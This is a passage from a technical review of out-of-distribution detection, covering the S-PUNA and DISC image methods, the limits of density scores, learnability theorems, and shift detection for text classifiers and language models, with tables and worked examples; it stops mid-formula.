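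The table shows the AUROC for detecting four kinds of deviated image. GenImage contains AI-generated pictures of ImageNet classes. The bottom row gives the AUROC for the ordinary Mahalanobis score, which uses no deviated images, on the same type of transformer.

| Deviated images used in training | ImageNet-V2 | GenImage | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 96.4 | 91.0 | 81.0 | 70.0 |
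| GenImage | 89.7 | 99.4 | 81.7 | 72.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 79.2 | 87.3 | 97.3 | 68.2 |
| ImageNet-C | 62.8 | 56.8 | 71.2 | 99.7 |
| None (Mahalanobis) | 58.6 | 59.4 | 86.0 | 75.1 |

S-PUNA averages 98.2% when training and testing use the same kind of deviated image, and 76.0% when they differ. Gabetni and colleagues say that it transfers robustly, which is fair for transfer between ImageNet-V2 and GenImage. Those two sets are hard to detect without training, so a gain of about 30 points over the Mahalanobis score is large. It is less clear what the detector learned. ImageNet-V2 is supposed to resemble the original photographs, so a score of 96.4% suggests a systematic difference in how its creators selected or processed the pictures, and generated images might share some of those traces.

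Training on ImageNet-C transferred worst, even though the dataset includes 15 types of corruption. Variety within one family of shifts was evidently not enough. (Only the AUROC figures are useful here, because the paper also reports an FPR95 of 0.36% for the detector trained on ImageNet-V2 and tested on GenImage. An FPR95 that low would require an AUROC of at least 94.6%, not 91.0%.)

On the renditions in ImageNet-R and the corruptions in ImageNet-C, S-PUNA trained on any of the other sets had a lower AUROC than the Mahalanobis score, which needs no deviated images for training. The comparison isn't exact, because S-PUNA uses a middle layer and the Mahalanobis score normally uses the last one. Still, by these figures, someone who expected corrupted photographs but had only paintings and sketches to train on would have done better with the Mahalanobis score.

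## DISC: using many measurements to name the kind of shift

A deviated input and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input can have the same score, and then no threshold can separate them. Suppose a detector like InputReflector measures distances of 0 to 1 for in-distribution inputs, 1 to 3 for deviated inputs and 2 to 5 for OOD inputs, spread evenly within each group. A lower threshold of 1 separates the in-distribution inputs from the rest, but any upper threshold misplaces some inputs. The system raises an alarm about half of the deviated inputs if the upper threshold is 2, and sends a third of the OOD inputs to the repair step if it is 3. A threshold of 2.5 still misplaces a quarter of the deviated inputs and a sixth of the OOD inputs.

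Another measurement might tell these cases apart. A blurred 7 and a shirt could both lie at a distance of 2.4, but only the shirt has sharp edges. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues present DISC, which describes each image by many measurements and uses them to name the kind of shift. BROAD's ensemble also starts from several scores, but it merges them into one density and rejects all shifts without distinguishing between them.

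Jaziri and colleagues found this overlap when they plotted the scores of nine detectors for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Each kind of shifted image scored differently from ordinary photographs, but the scores of the different kinds overlapped heavily. The order was mostly the same across detectors, with adversarial images and mirror images closest to ordinary photographs and butterflies and MNIST digits further away.

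### A proof with four points

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that every detector that relies on a single score is useless against some outliers. The proof assumes only that different inputs can share a score. If they can, some other distribution of inputs produces exactly the same distribution of scores as the training data. Jaziri and colleagues extended this result by showing that at least two different distributions do so.

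For example, suppose the training distribution P gives −2, −1, 1 and 2 equal probability, and the score is |x|. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be two other distributions over the same points.

| Input | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability under P | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Probability under Q₁ | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Probability under Q₂ | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The score is 1 with probability 1/4 + 1/4 under P, 1/8 + 3/8 under Q₁, and 3/8 + 1/8 under Q₂, which is 1/2 in each case. A detector that rejects scores above 1.5 therefore rejects half the inputs from each distribution. Any rule based on |x| rejects the same share of inputs from all three, so it is no better than guessing.

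The general proof does the same for every score that several inputs share. It splits those inputs into two parts and moves some probability from one part to the other. This changes the distribution of the inputs but not how common the score is. Moving probability in the opposite direction gives the other distribution.

The theorem proves that such distributions exist, but it doesn't show that they occur in real photographs. If the outliers were −6 and 6, |x| would detect every one. If the deviated inputs were −4 and 4, two thresholds would separate all three groups. Only experiments can show whether blurred dogs get the same scores as butterflies, so the overlapping plots are more important evidence than the theorem.

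The theorem also doesn't show that using many measurements is better in itself. Extra measurements help only if their values differ between inputs that the system actually receives. In the example, adding x² to |x| would achieve nothing, because x and −x have the same square, while x alone tells all four points apart. The proof also works for a list of measurements if different images can share the same list, as they can in DISC.

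### Why estimated density does not settle the matter

Density models have a poor record, even though the density of the training distribution is the obvious candidate for a better single score. When trained on CIFAR-10, they assign higher probability to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10's own photographs. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* attributes this to a bias towards simple images, which consistently receive the highest probabilities.

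One explanation is that house numbers really have a high density but occupy a region so small that a random sample almost never lands there. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that the models are wrong. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with unlimited samples, so a perfect model should give house numbers a density of zero. If so, density would be a perfect score, and the remaining task would be to estimate it better.

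But if outliers can fall where ordinary inputs also occur, even the exact density may not be the best score. Li and colleagues illustrate this with ordinary inputs from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and outliers from N(2, 1). The exact density of the ordinary inputs depends only on the distance from 0, so it treats −2 and 2 as equally suspicious. The ratio of the two densities shows how different these points are:

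$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})} = \frac{e^{-(x-2)^2/2}}{e^{-x^2/2}} = e^{2x-2}$$

The outlier density is about 7.4 times the ordinary density at x = 2 and about 0.0025 times at x = −2. A detector that uses the exact density of the ordinary inputs has an AUROC of 85.5%. If the developer wrongly models the ordinary inputs as N(−2, 1), the AUROC rises to 92.1%, because almost all inputs then score lower the further right they lie. However far left the mean already is, moving it further left raises the AUROC very slightly, even though it makes the model less accurate.

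This wrong model works only because the outliers are on the right. If they came from N(−2, 1), it would score most of them as more normal than ordinary inputs, while the exact density would still achieve 85.5%. The ratio is the best score, but computing it requires some knowledge of the outliers.

The same tension occurs in real networks. The Mahalanobis score relies on a Gaussian model of a classifier's embeddings. For a ResNet-50, Li and colleagues gradually replaced this model's estimated covariance matrix with one that ignores how the embeddings spread. As they did so, the Gaussian model fitted ordinary ImageNet photographs less well, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

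Density also depends on how a developer records the data. Suppose a brightness x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that its density is 1 everywhere. If a camera stores y = x² instead, the density becomes 1/(2√y). An image with x = 0.1 now has a density of 5, and one with x = 0.9 has a density of 0.56, although neither image has changed. The ratio of two distributions' densities for the same image stays the same, because the change of scale multiplies both densities by the same factor.

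Even an exact, sensibly recorded density may reflect distinctions that a user doesn't care about. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the pictures show cats, each cat breed accounts for 5% of the pictures and each dog breed for 0.05%. A model that captures these frequencies assigns a typical dog a hundredth of the probability of a typical cat. This difference doesn't help to detect animals other than cats and dogs.

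Some researchers therefore test whether an input is typical instead of whether its density is high. For example, if inputs have 100 independent standard normal coordinates, the point with all coordinates equal to 0 has the highest density, but samples nearly always lie about 10 units away from it, so its length is very unusual. A point with all coordinates equal to 1 has a length of exactly 10 and looks typical. If we average the coordinates, samples are usually within 0.2 of zero. The zero point now looks typical, while the average for the point of ones is 10 standard deviations from zero. Choosing between length and average again requires some idea of what the outliers are like, but a detector that uses both would flag either point.

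### What detection requires in theory

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study the broader question of whether any method can learn to detect outliers from in-distribution data alone. They call detection learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible value as its training set grows, for every combination of in-distribution data and outliers in an agreed collection.

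They proved that detection is not learnable in this sense if the collection includes every combination, because ordinary inputs and outliers may then overlap. Suppose a picture could show either trousers, which a clothing classifier knows, or the digit 1, which it doesn't. Suppose also that the picture's density is 0.3 among ordinary inputs and 0.6 among outliers. If outliers make up 10% of all inputs, the detector should accept the picture, because 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 is more than 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. If they make up half, the products are 0.15 and 0.30, and the detector should reject it. The training data contain no outliers, so the detector cannot learn from them which case applies.

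Removing the overlap does not always make detection learnable. For detectors built from fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues found that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but no realistic training set could cover much of the range of possible images. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, each with 256 possible shades of grey, so the number of possible images has 1,889 digits. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. They are more optimistic about detecting images of new classes that also have a clearly different style.

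*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxed the definition of learnability by letting the amount of data needed depend on the unknown distribution. A lack of overlap between ordinary inputs and outliers was still not enough to make detection learnable, but detection becomes learnable if all outliers lie more than a known distance τ from every region where ordinary inputs occur.

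The method for this case is close to a nearest-neighbour detector. It accepts every input within τ of a training example, since no outlier can be that close. With training examples at 1.0, 1.4 and 2.1 and τ = 0.5, it accepts the range from 0.5 to 2.6. It may wrongly reject an ordinary input at 3, but such mistakes become rarer with more examples. If the gap between ordinary inputs and outliers could be arbitrarily small, a developer wouldn't know how far from the examples to accept inputs.

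One can assume a known limit on how abruptly the density of either group can change instead of assuming the gap. Calculating in advance how much data is enough also requires assuming that the ordinary inputs occupy a region of limited size. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties of this kind.

These theorems concern two groups, and sorting inputs into three is harder. A 7 can blur gradually into a smudge, with no gap between deviated and OOD inputs, so the guarantee for separated groups does not help set an upper threshold between them. DISC has no such guarantee either, and relies on labelled examples of each kind of shift and on measurements that happen to differ between them.

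### How DISC works

DISC uses a denoising diffusion model, which Jaziri and colleagues train only on in-distribution images. It should therefore restore an ordinary photograph well and make more noticeable changes to an unfamiliar image. For a new image x, the method runs as follows:

1. It adds random noise of strength σ, which gives a noisy image x_σ.
2. The diffusion model estimates the clean image from x_σ. This estimate is D_σ(x_σ).
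3. Several measures compare the images before and after denoising.
4. The method repeats this at other noise levels, 20 in total for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet.
5. It joins all the results into one vector.
6. A small neural network, trained on labelled examples of each kind of shift, reads the vector and names the kind.

An ideal denoiser satisfies

$$D_\sigma(x_\sigma) = x_\sigma + \sigma^2 \nabla \log p_\sigma(x_\sigma)$$

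where p_σ is the density of noisy training images. Denoising therefore moves an image towards more probable ones.

An invented example shows why several noise levels can be useful. Suppose images have two independent, normally distributed features with mean 0: a coarse one with a variance of 100, such as the overall layout, and a fine one with a variance of 1, such as the texture. For a feature with variance v and value u, the ideal denoiser moves the value towards zero by an average of

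$$\frac{\sigma^2}{v + \sigma^2}\,u$$

Image A has an unusual layout, with a coarse value of 30, and image B has an unusual texture, with a fine value of 3. Both values are three standard deviations from the mean. With a noise variance of 1, denoising changes A's layout by 0.3 and B's texture by 1.5. With a noise variance of 100, it changes them by 15 and 3. B therefore changes more than A under light noise but less under heavy noise, so comparing the results at both noise levels shows whether the layout or the texture is unusual.

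DISC also varies what it measures. The mean squared error compares images pixel by pixel. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows, and LPIPS compares the features that another neural network extracts. Local complexity measures how stable the network's internal representation is under small changes. The remaining measures describe texture, through patterns of neighbouring pixels and through wavelets, which separate coarse detail from fine detail. (The paper's formula compares the denoised image with the noisy one, while its notes on the implementation describe some comparisons with the original.)

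The texture measures produce histograms, which DISC compares using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is zero for identical histograms and grows as they differ. For two histograms h and g with bins k, it is

$$\sum_k h_k \log \frac{h_k}{g_k}$$

If one histogram has half its values in each of two bins and the other has 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or 0.51.

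If each of the six measures produced one number per noise level, 20 noise levels would give a vector of 120 numbers. Jaziri and colleagues use this vector for ordinary detection as well as for naming the shift. Their detector is an isolation forest, which divides the data by random splits and treats a point as unusual if a few splits isolate it. They train the forest only on in-distribution vectors.

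### Naming shifts on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The CIFAR-10 experiment used five kinds of shifted image: adversarial photographs, mirror images, photographs with a black patch over about 20% of the picture, butterflies and MNIST digits. The ImageNet experiment used MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet-O (new classes), ImageNet-C (corruptions) and ImageNet-A (photographs of known classes that classifiers tend to get wrong).

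The table shows how often each method named the right kind. In the "trained" columns, a small network learned from labelled examples. In the "clustered" columns, an algorithm grouped the images without labels, and the researchers then matched its groups to the true kinds as favourably as possible. "All older scores" joins ten scores, including MSP, energy and ViM, into one vector. "Pixel error only" uses DISC's diffusion model with a single measure.

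| Input to the network or clustering | CIFAR-10, trained | CIFAR-10, clustered | ImageNet, trained | ImageNet, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 37.6 | 35.5 | 20.2 | 19.2 |
| Energy | 43.1 | 41.6 | 23.5 | 23.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 49.6 | 49.4 | 19.0 | 18.7 |
| All older scores | 70.8 | 49.1 | 33.7 | 23.4 |
| Pixel error only | 38.2 | 39.7 | 39.1 | 32.8 |
| DISC | 71.3 | 51.2 | 62.0 | 47.8 |

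Guessing among five equally common kinds would be right 20% of the time. With five groups, the favourable matching can't give less than 20%, but several of the ImageNet results are lower, so the network may also have had to recognise ordinary images as a sixth group. Guessing would then be right about 17% of the time.

On CIFAR-10, nearly all the gain comes from using several scores together. Combining the older scores raises accuracy from 37.6% with MSP alone to 70.8%, and DISC adds only half a point, less than the variation between training runs. The older scores tend to put the shifts in the same order on average, but they evidently differ on enough individual images to be useful together. A network that receives a single score cannot use these differences, because it can only divide that score's range into intervals and assign a kind of shift to each.

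This is good evidence for the argument against single scores, but not for using diffusion models. A developer who already computes ten older scores would gain little from DISC on these images. Without labels, the combined scores did no better than the Mahalanobis score alone, so using several scores helped mainly when the network had labeled examples from which to learn how to combine them.

On ImageNet, DISC's lead is much larger. It was right 62.0% of the time, compared with 33.7% for the ten older scores combined. Even pixel error alone did better than the combined scores.

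This lead might be smaller with full-sized images, because the test may have put the older scores at a disadvantage. Jaziri and colleagues shrank the ImageNet photographs to 64 × 64 pixels, whereas an ordinary ResNet-50 is designed for images of about 224 × 224. If the classifier received the small images, as the description suggests, its confidence would be unreliable. MSP separated ordinary from shifted images with an average AUROC of only 50.2%. On CIFAR-10 images it scored 15.0%, so the classifier was usually more confident about those than about ImageNet photographs. By comparison, MSP scored 79.8% on ImageNet-OOD.

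### Which shifts it detects

The appendix gives the AUROC for detecting each kind of shifted image with ImageNet as the training data. These results come from isolation forests, which were trained without examples of the shifts. "Texture" is the measure based on patterns of neighbouring pixels, and the next two rows also use one measure each.

| Score | ImageNet-A | Mirrored | ImageNet-O | Black patch | ImageNet-C | Butterflies | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
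|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 54.7 | 49.4 | 60.1 | 89.8 | 55.5 | 63.8 | 95.6 | 99.5 |
| Pixel error | 54.4 | 50.5 | 61.1 | 48.2 | 53.0 | 98.3 | 55.8 | 98.9 |
| LPIPS | 62.6 | 50.6 | 62.7 | 68.5 | 60.6 | 70.5 | 83.7 | 47.4 |
| DISC, all measures | 60.7 | 50.7 | 65.8 | 76.7 | 55.7 | 93.9 | 80.1 | 98.9 |
| Mahalanobis with ODIN | 47.2 | 48.0 | 69.0 | 72.1 | 50.3 | 88.0 | 74.3 | 76.3 |

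The measures respond to different shifts. Texture detects a black patch that pixel error misses, but it often misses butterflies, which pixel error detects. LPIPS can't distinguish MNIST digits from photographs, although the other two measures do so almost perfectly.

However, combining the measurements can lower the score. On CIFAR-10 images, texture alone scores 95.6%, while the full set scores 80.1%. Nothing in the isolation forest identifies which measures matter for a new kind of image, so the uninformative ones dilute the useful one. Irrelevant directions in an embedding affect the Mahalanobis score in the same way.

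DISC averages 72.8% over the eight sets, compared with 65.3% for the best older score, but it is weak on several of them. It barely detects corrupted photographs, perhaps because shrinking an image removes much of the noise and fine detail. It cannot detect mirrored photographs at all, but this matters little because a mirrored dog looks as natural as the original. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, DISC averaged an AUROC of 82.6%, the same as MSP and slightly below the Mahalanobis score's 84.2%.

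For tables of numbers, where texture has no meaning, DISC combines the reconstruction error with a check for changes in the order of the values. Its average AUROC was 86.0%, compared with 85.0% for the reconstruction error alone. Using several measurements is therefore much more useful for identifying the kind of shift than for detecting that a shift has occurred.

Using several measures improved accuracy more than using several noise levels. The trained network correctly identified 60.6% of the ImageNet shifts with all the measures and noise levels, and 56.8% with all the measures at only the single best noise level. With all the noise levels but only one measure, it identified 39.1% using pixel error and 50.3% using SSIM. Leaving out any one of the six measures lowered accuracy by at most 3.3 points, which suggests that they overlap a good deal.

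Small differences between these figures mean little, because the complete method's accuracy on ImageNet varies between experiments. It is 62.0% in the main comparison, 60.6% in the test of noise levels and 72.1% in a comparison of ways to measure divergence. The paper doesn't explain why the last figure is so much higher.

### A new kind of shift

The network that names the shifts was trained and tested on the same kinds of shift, so the experiment doesn't show how it would handle a new kind. A network trained on black patches, mirror images, adversarial images, butterflies and digits has no output for fog, so it has to label a foggy photograph as one of those kinds. Similarly, a digit classifier has to label a picture of a shirt as a digit.

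The system could leave a shift unnamed if its vector is unlike all the examples, but that check would be another OOD detector, with the usual difficulties. Clustering avoids labelled examples, but the researchers gave the algorithm the number of kinds of shift, which an operator may not know.

A stricter experiment would leave one kind of shift out of training and test whether the network at least places it in the right broad group, for instance by classifying fog as a deviated input. The network might fail this test, since the S-PUNA detector did much worse on kinds of deviated image it had not trained on.

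### Names that do not decide what to do

Jaziri and colleagues treat every dataset and every distortion as its own category, because the right response can differ even between two deviated inputs. A system might remove noise from one image and turn another the right way up. But the categories don't correspond to the choice between repairing and refusing an input, so high accuracy at naming them doesn't guarantee good decisions.

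In the CIFAR-10 experiment, adversarial, mirrored and patched photographs keep their labels and are deviated inputs, while butterflies and digits are OOD. With 100 images of each kind, an accuracy of 71.3% would mean about 144 errors. None of these would put an image in the wrong broad group if the network only confused mirrored photographs with patched ones, but all of them would if it only confused patched photographs with butterflies. The paper doesn't break down the errors. Its plots of the older scores suggest that many of the errors are harmless, because the altered photographs lie close together and the digits lie far away. But the plots also show some butterflies mixed with ordinary photographs, and confusing these two kinds is dangerous.

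Some category names are misleading for ImageNet. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both include dogs and trucks, so a small picture of a dog from CIFAR-10 is a deviated input for an ImageNet classifier, although the experiment treats all of CIFAR-10 as a single kind of shift. ImageNet also has several butterfly classes, so DISC's 93.9% on butterflies probably reflects the look of the photographs, which come from a Smithsonian collection, more than a new subject.

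A developer could train the same network directly on the labels "in-distribution", "deviated" and "out-of-distribution" (OOD). The measurements might not suit this task, because most of them describe an image's appearance, while whether it is deviated or OOD depends on its subject. A sketch of a dog and a sketch of an unknown animal may have very similar textures and reconstruction errors. DISC would probably also need a classifier's embedding, which contains more information about the subject.

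The diffusion model may also restore unfamiliar images too well. Li and colleagues tested the Diffusion Transformer, a large model trained on ImageNet, by using its denoising error as a score. The score worked reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures, because the model could often restore textures it had never trained on. DISC uses more measures than this test did, but most of them depend on the difference that denoising makes, so they may reveal little about an unfamiliar image when denoising makes little difference to it.

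### Fewer labels and fewer steps

*Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models* (Bhuyan, 2026) does not use labelled outliers. The method turns images into embeddings with several encoder networks and fits a separate diffusion model to each encoder's embeddings. It then uses only in-distribution data to work out which types of shift each encoder is sensitive to.

Tippett's method, which gives the paper its title, combines the detectors using the smallest of their p-values. Each p-value is the probability that an ordinary input would look at least as unusual to that detector. Suppose three independent detectors give 0.4, 0.001 and 0.6. The chance that at least one of the three p-values would be as small as 0.001 for an ordinary input is 1 − 0.999³, or about 0.003. The input is therefore suspicious even though two of its p-values are unremarkable, and averaging the three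 would hide this. The minimum is again a single number, but recording which encoder produced it could give an operator a hint about the kind of shift.

DISC is also slow, because it needs 10 to 20 denoising steps for each image, plus all the comparisons, while MSP needs only the classifier's ordinary output. Jaziri and colleagues compare the computation to that of running an ensemble of networks, and consider it justified when an operator needs to know what kind of shift has occurred as well as whether there is one. *SCOPED* describes a diffusion-based detector that runs its network about a tenth as often as earlier ones and is nearly as accurate as the best of them. It does this by combining two properties of the diffusion model's output into one statistic, so it detects shifts faster but doesn't identify their kind.

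## Text and language models: when topic, style and task shift

Text can depart from a model's training data in much the same ways as images. A classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative can still label a restaurant review, but neither label fits a request to book a table. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide shifts in text into background shift and semantic shift. A change from film reviews to restaurant reviews is a background shift, because "meal" replaces "film" while the words of praise stay much the same. A semantic shift occurs when a news classifier trained on five topics receives articles on a sixth. Arora, Huang and He exclude changes of task, such as the booking request, because users usually know what a system is for.

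### Which detector notices which shift

As in SEM, the image detector that subtracts style, Arora and colleagues treat the semantic features s of a text x as independent of its background features b. They also assume that only s depends on the label y. A classifier's probabilities then depend only on s:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(s \mid y)\,p(b)\,p(y) \propto p(s \mid y)\,p(y)$$

The factor p(b) is the same for every label, so it drops out when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. A density model estimates p(x) = p(s)p(b) and therefore reacts to both. For text, the usual density score is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the words u₁, …, u_N:

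$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right)$$

Suppose a classifier reads two reviews, "superb film" and "superb meal", and half of all reviews are positive. If "superb" has a probability of 0.004 in positive reviews and 0.001 in negative ones, its average probability is 0.0025. Suppose also that "film" has a probability of 0.01 and "meal" 0.0001, whatever the label. The classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.004/0.005, or 80%, for both texts. The perplexity is 1/√(0.0025 × 0.01), or 200, for "superb film" and 2,000 for "superb meal".

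Arora and colleagues tested this on real text with 14 pairs of datasets. They computed MSP with RoBERTa, a language model they trained further on each classification task, and perplexity with a GPT-2 model of similar size, trained further on the same texts. SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews, and Yelp contains business reviews. SNLI, Multi-NLI and RTE are datasets for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. RTE has only two labels, "implies" and "does not imply". The table shows the AUROC for some of the pairs, with the classifier's accuracy on its own test data in brackets.

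| Training text | Shifted text | Shift | Perplexity | MSP | Accuracy on shifted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 5 topics | News, 36 other topics | semantic | 60.2 | 78.9 | none possible |
| Wikipedia, 4 classes | Wikipedia, 10 other classes | semantic | 75.4 | 88.8 | none possible |
| SST-2 | Yelp | background | 98.7 | 57.5 | 94.4 (93.8) |
| IMDB | Yelp | background | 77.9 | 67.1 | 95.4 (95.5) |
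| SNLI | Multi-NLI | background | 96.7 | 75.6 | 77.9 (90.1) |
| Multi-NLI | SNLI | background | 75.7 | 56.1 | 80.4 (84.8) |
| Multi-NLI | RTE | background | 68.0 | 76.5 | 76.5 (84.8) |

MSP did better on both semantic pairs, and perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background pairs. The exception was RTE with a classifier trained on Multi-NLI.

Whether perplexity's success is useful depends on which inputs an operator wants to reject. The SST-2 classifier was slightly more accurate on Yelp than on its own test data, so a monitor that used perplexity to reject Yelp reviews would discard about 17 correct predictions for every wrong one. Arora and colleagues make a similar point and suggest that adapting the model may be better than detection when the shift is mostly in the background. MSP scored close to 50% on these reviews because the classifier was about as confident on them as on SST-2,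 and its accuracy justified that confidence.

Confidence can also stay high when accuracy falls. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) tested a classifier that decides whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The classifier performed well below its usual level on ten domains, each left out of training in turn. Yet it gave 99.4% of 10,000 texts from these domains a probability of at most 5% or at least 95%, so MSP could hardly have detected this background shift.

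Perplexity is poor at detecting repetitive text. When Arora and colleagues appended "and true is true" five times to the first sentence of Multi-NLI examples, perplexity detected the change with an AUROC of only 19.6%. The padded text had lower perplexity than ordinary text, much as density models for images assign higher likelihood to simple pictures. Perplexity also failed to detect a spelling mistake in one word of the first sentence, with an AUROC of 43.9%.

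### When background changes the meaning

"It sent me to sleep within ten minutes" is a complaint in a film review but praise in a mattress review. The label here depends on the product, which is meant to be a background feature, so the independence assumption fails and p(b) no longer cancels in the formula above. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that they separate the two kinds of feature for simplicity.

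If that sentence is the whole review, a film classifier will probably call the mattress review negative. The words are ordinary for a film review, so a detector based on appearance should accept it. The correct label, "positive", is one of the classifier's classes, so a new-class detector should accept it too. Only failure detection would count it as an input to reject. This isn't covariate shift, because the same text has a different correct label for a mattress than for a film.

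Arora and colleagues also use "semantic shift" more broadly than this report does. One of their semantic tests uses IMDB reviews that people edited as little as possible to reverse the opinion. The correct label for each edited review is still one of the classifier's classes, so the reviews are not OOD in the sense of belonging to a new class. Neither perplexity (53.5%) nor MSP (63.7%) detected them well, but a detector for new classes shouldn't be expected to flag them.

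### Is SNLI out-of-distribution for a Multi-NLI model?

Li and colleagues used natural language inference to show that confidence scores fail on text, as they do on images. They tested BART, a language model fine-tuned on Multi-NLI, where it was 96.3% accurate. They also gave it inputs from SNLI, whose sentences derive from image captions, and QNLI, which pairs questions with Wikipedia sentences. They set thresholds for four scores, including MSP and energy, so that each accepted 95% of Multi-NLI examples.

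At that threshold, the scores accepted between 95.0% and 95.7% of SNLI inputs, so they were no better than guessing. For QNLI, the paper's text gives above 92%, but its table lists 82.6% to 88.4%. The claim that the model accepted over 90% of the shifted inputs is therefore reliable only for SNLI.

Li and colleagues count both results as failures. This is doubtful for SNLI, which has the same task and three labels as Multi-NLI. Its examples are deviated inputs by the definitions used here, so a new-class detector that accepts 95% of them is working correctly.

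The same label may mean different things in the two datasets. "A man is asleep" and "A man is cooking" contradict each other if both describe the same photograph, but not if they may be about different men. If the people who labelled the two datasets had followed different conventions here, the correct label would depend on the dataset. Any such difference seems small, because Arora and colleagues' Multi-NLI classifier was right on 80.4% of SNLI, only 4.4 points below its accuracy on Multi-NLI. If BART does about as well, rejecting all of SNLI would discard about four right answers for every wrong one.

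The scores may still be flawed, because a failure detector should reject the SNLI examples that the model gets wrong. Li and colleagues' figures don't show whether those examples had lower confidence than the rest.

QNLI is a better example of an OOD input. Its task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and a question makes no claim that another sentence could imply or contradict. Its positive label is called "entailment", but here the word means that the sentence answers the question. Arora and colleagues set aside this change of task as unrealistic, but it matters more for models that accept any request.

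### General-purpose models have no list of labels

A general-purpose language model can write any text, so almost every input has some correct response, even if it is only a request for clarification. If "out-of-distribution" (OOD) means that none of the model's possible outputs is right, almost no input is OOD. More inputs count as OOD when an operator narrows the model's task. For example, a hospital that wants its assistant to answer only medical questions can treat a question about tax law as OOD, even though the underlying model could answer it.

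It is difficult to tell from a text's appearance whether it is in-distribution for a language model. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that training on data from across the web has blurred the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Developers also rarely disclose that data in full.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, respond by defining the term separately for each stage of training. These stages usually include pretraining on a broad collection of text, training on instructions with model answers, and training on people's preferences. An input x is OOD for stage k if, for example,

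$$p_k(x) < \tau_k$$

where p_k is the distribution of that stage's data and τ_k is a threshold. This is the appearance boundary, drawn several times. A coding instruction in an odd format may be familiar from pretraining but unlike anything in the instruction data. The model may then have the knowledge it needs and still not follow the instruction, and supplying more facts would not help.

The definition is clearer than a single dividing line but hard to apply, because someone has to decide which stages matter for a task, and p_k is often unknown. Wang and colleagues call a distribution unobservable when no sample of it is available, as is common for the pretraining data of commercial models.

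*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's own perplexity as a substitute for comparing a text directly with the training data. In a check on OLMo, whose training data is public, the model's perplexity on a statement was closely related to how often the statement's word sequences occurred in that data. But translating statements into French or Spanish did not measurably raise perplexity, even though it made true and false statements harder to tell apart using the model's internal values.

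When a developer trains a general model further for one job, the new training data provides a clearer reference for what counts as in-distribution. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method that compares the probabilities that the original model and the further-trained model assign to a text. If the further training made the text much more probable, the text probably resembles the new data. The comparison should also reduce the effect of repetition, which largely cancels because both models assign high probability to repeated phrases.

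### Two detectors that judge by appearance

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) studies a model trained to summarise BBC news articles. The model generates text and has no classes, so the paper defines an input as OOD if its density under the distribution of training articles is below a threshold. Language models represent a text as one embedding per token (a word or part of a word), and earlier detectors averaged these embeddings before measuring a distance. Averaging can hide the difference between ordinary texts and outliers. For example, if the tokens of ordinary texts lie near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those of outliers near (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both kinds of text average to (0, 0).

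AP-OOD instead learns several directions in which to compare texts, and in each one it gives more weight to the tokens that stand out. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, it reached an AUROC of 97.5%, compared with 69.0% for the Mahalanobis distance between averages. Across four sets of outliers, which also included Reddit posts and chat dialogues, its FPR95 was 4.7%, compared with 27.8% for the best earlier method.

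A CNN article is still a news article with a correct summary, so judged by task it is a deviated input. Hofmann and colleagues have reason to worry about it, because a BBC-trained model they cite often produced "All images are copyrighted" when given CNN articles. But a detector that recognises the publisher would reject the good summaries along with the bad ones.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, also draw the line by appearance, with spelling mistakes as the shift. They argue that a truly OOD dataset is hard to define for a large model, so they began with a small one that they had trained only on cleanly spelled children's stories. Their detector is a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds a model's internal values h from a small number of active features. Its score is

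$$F(h)=\frac{\lVert h-Dz\rVert^2}{s}+\sum_i z_i\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

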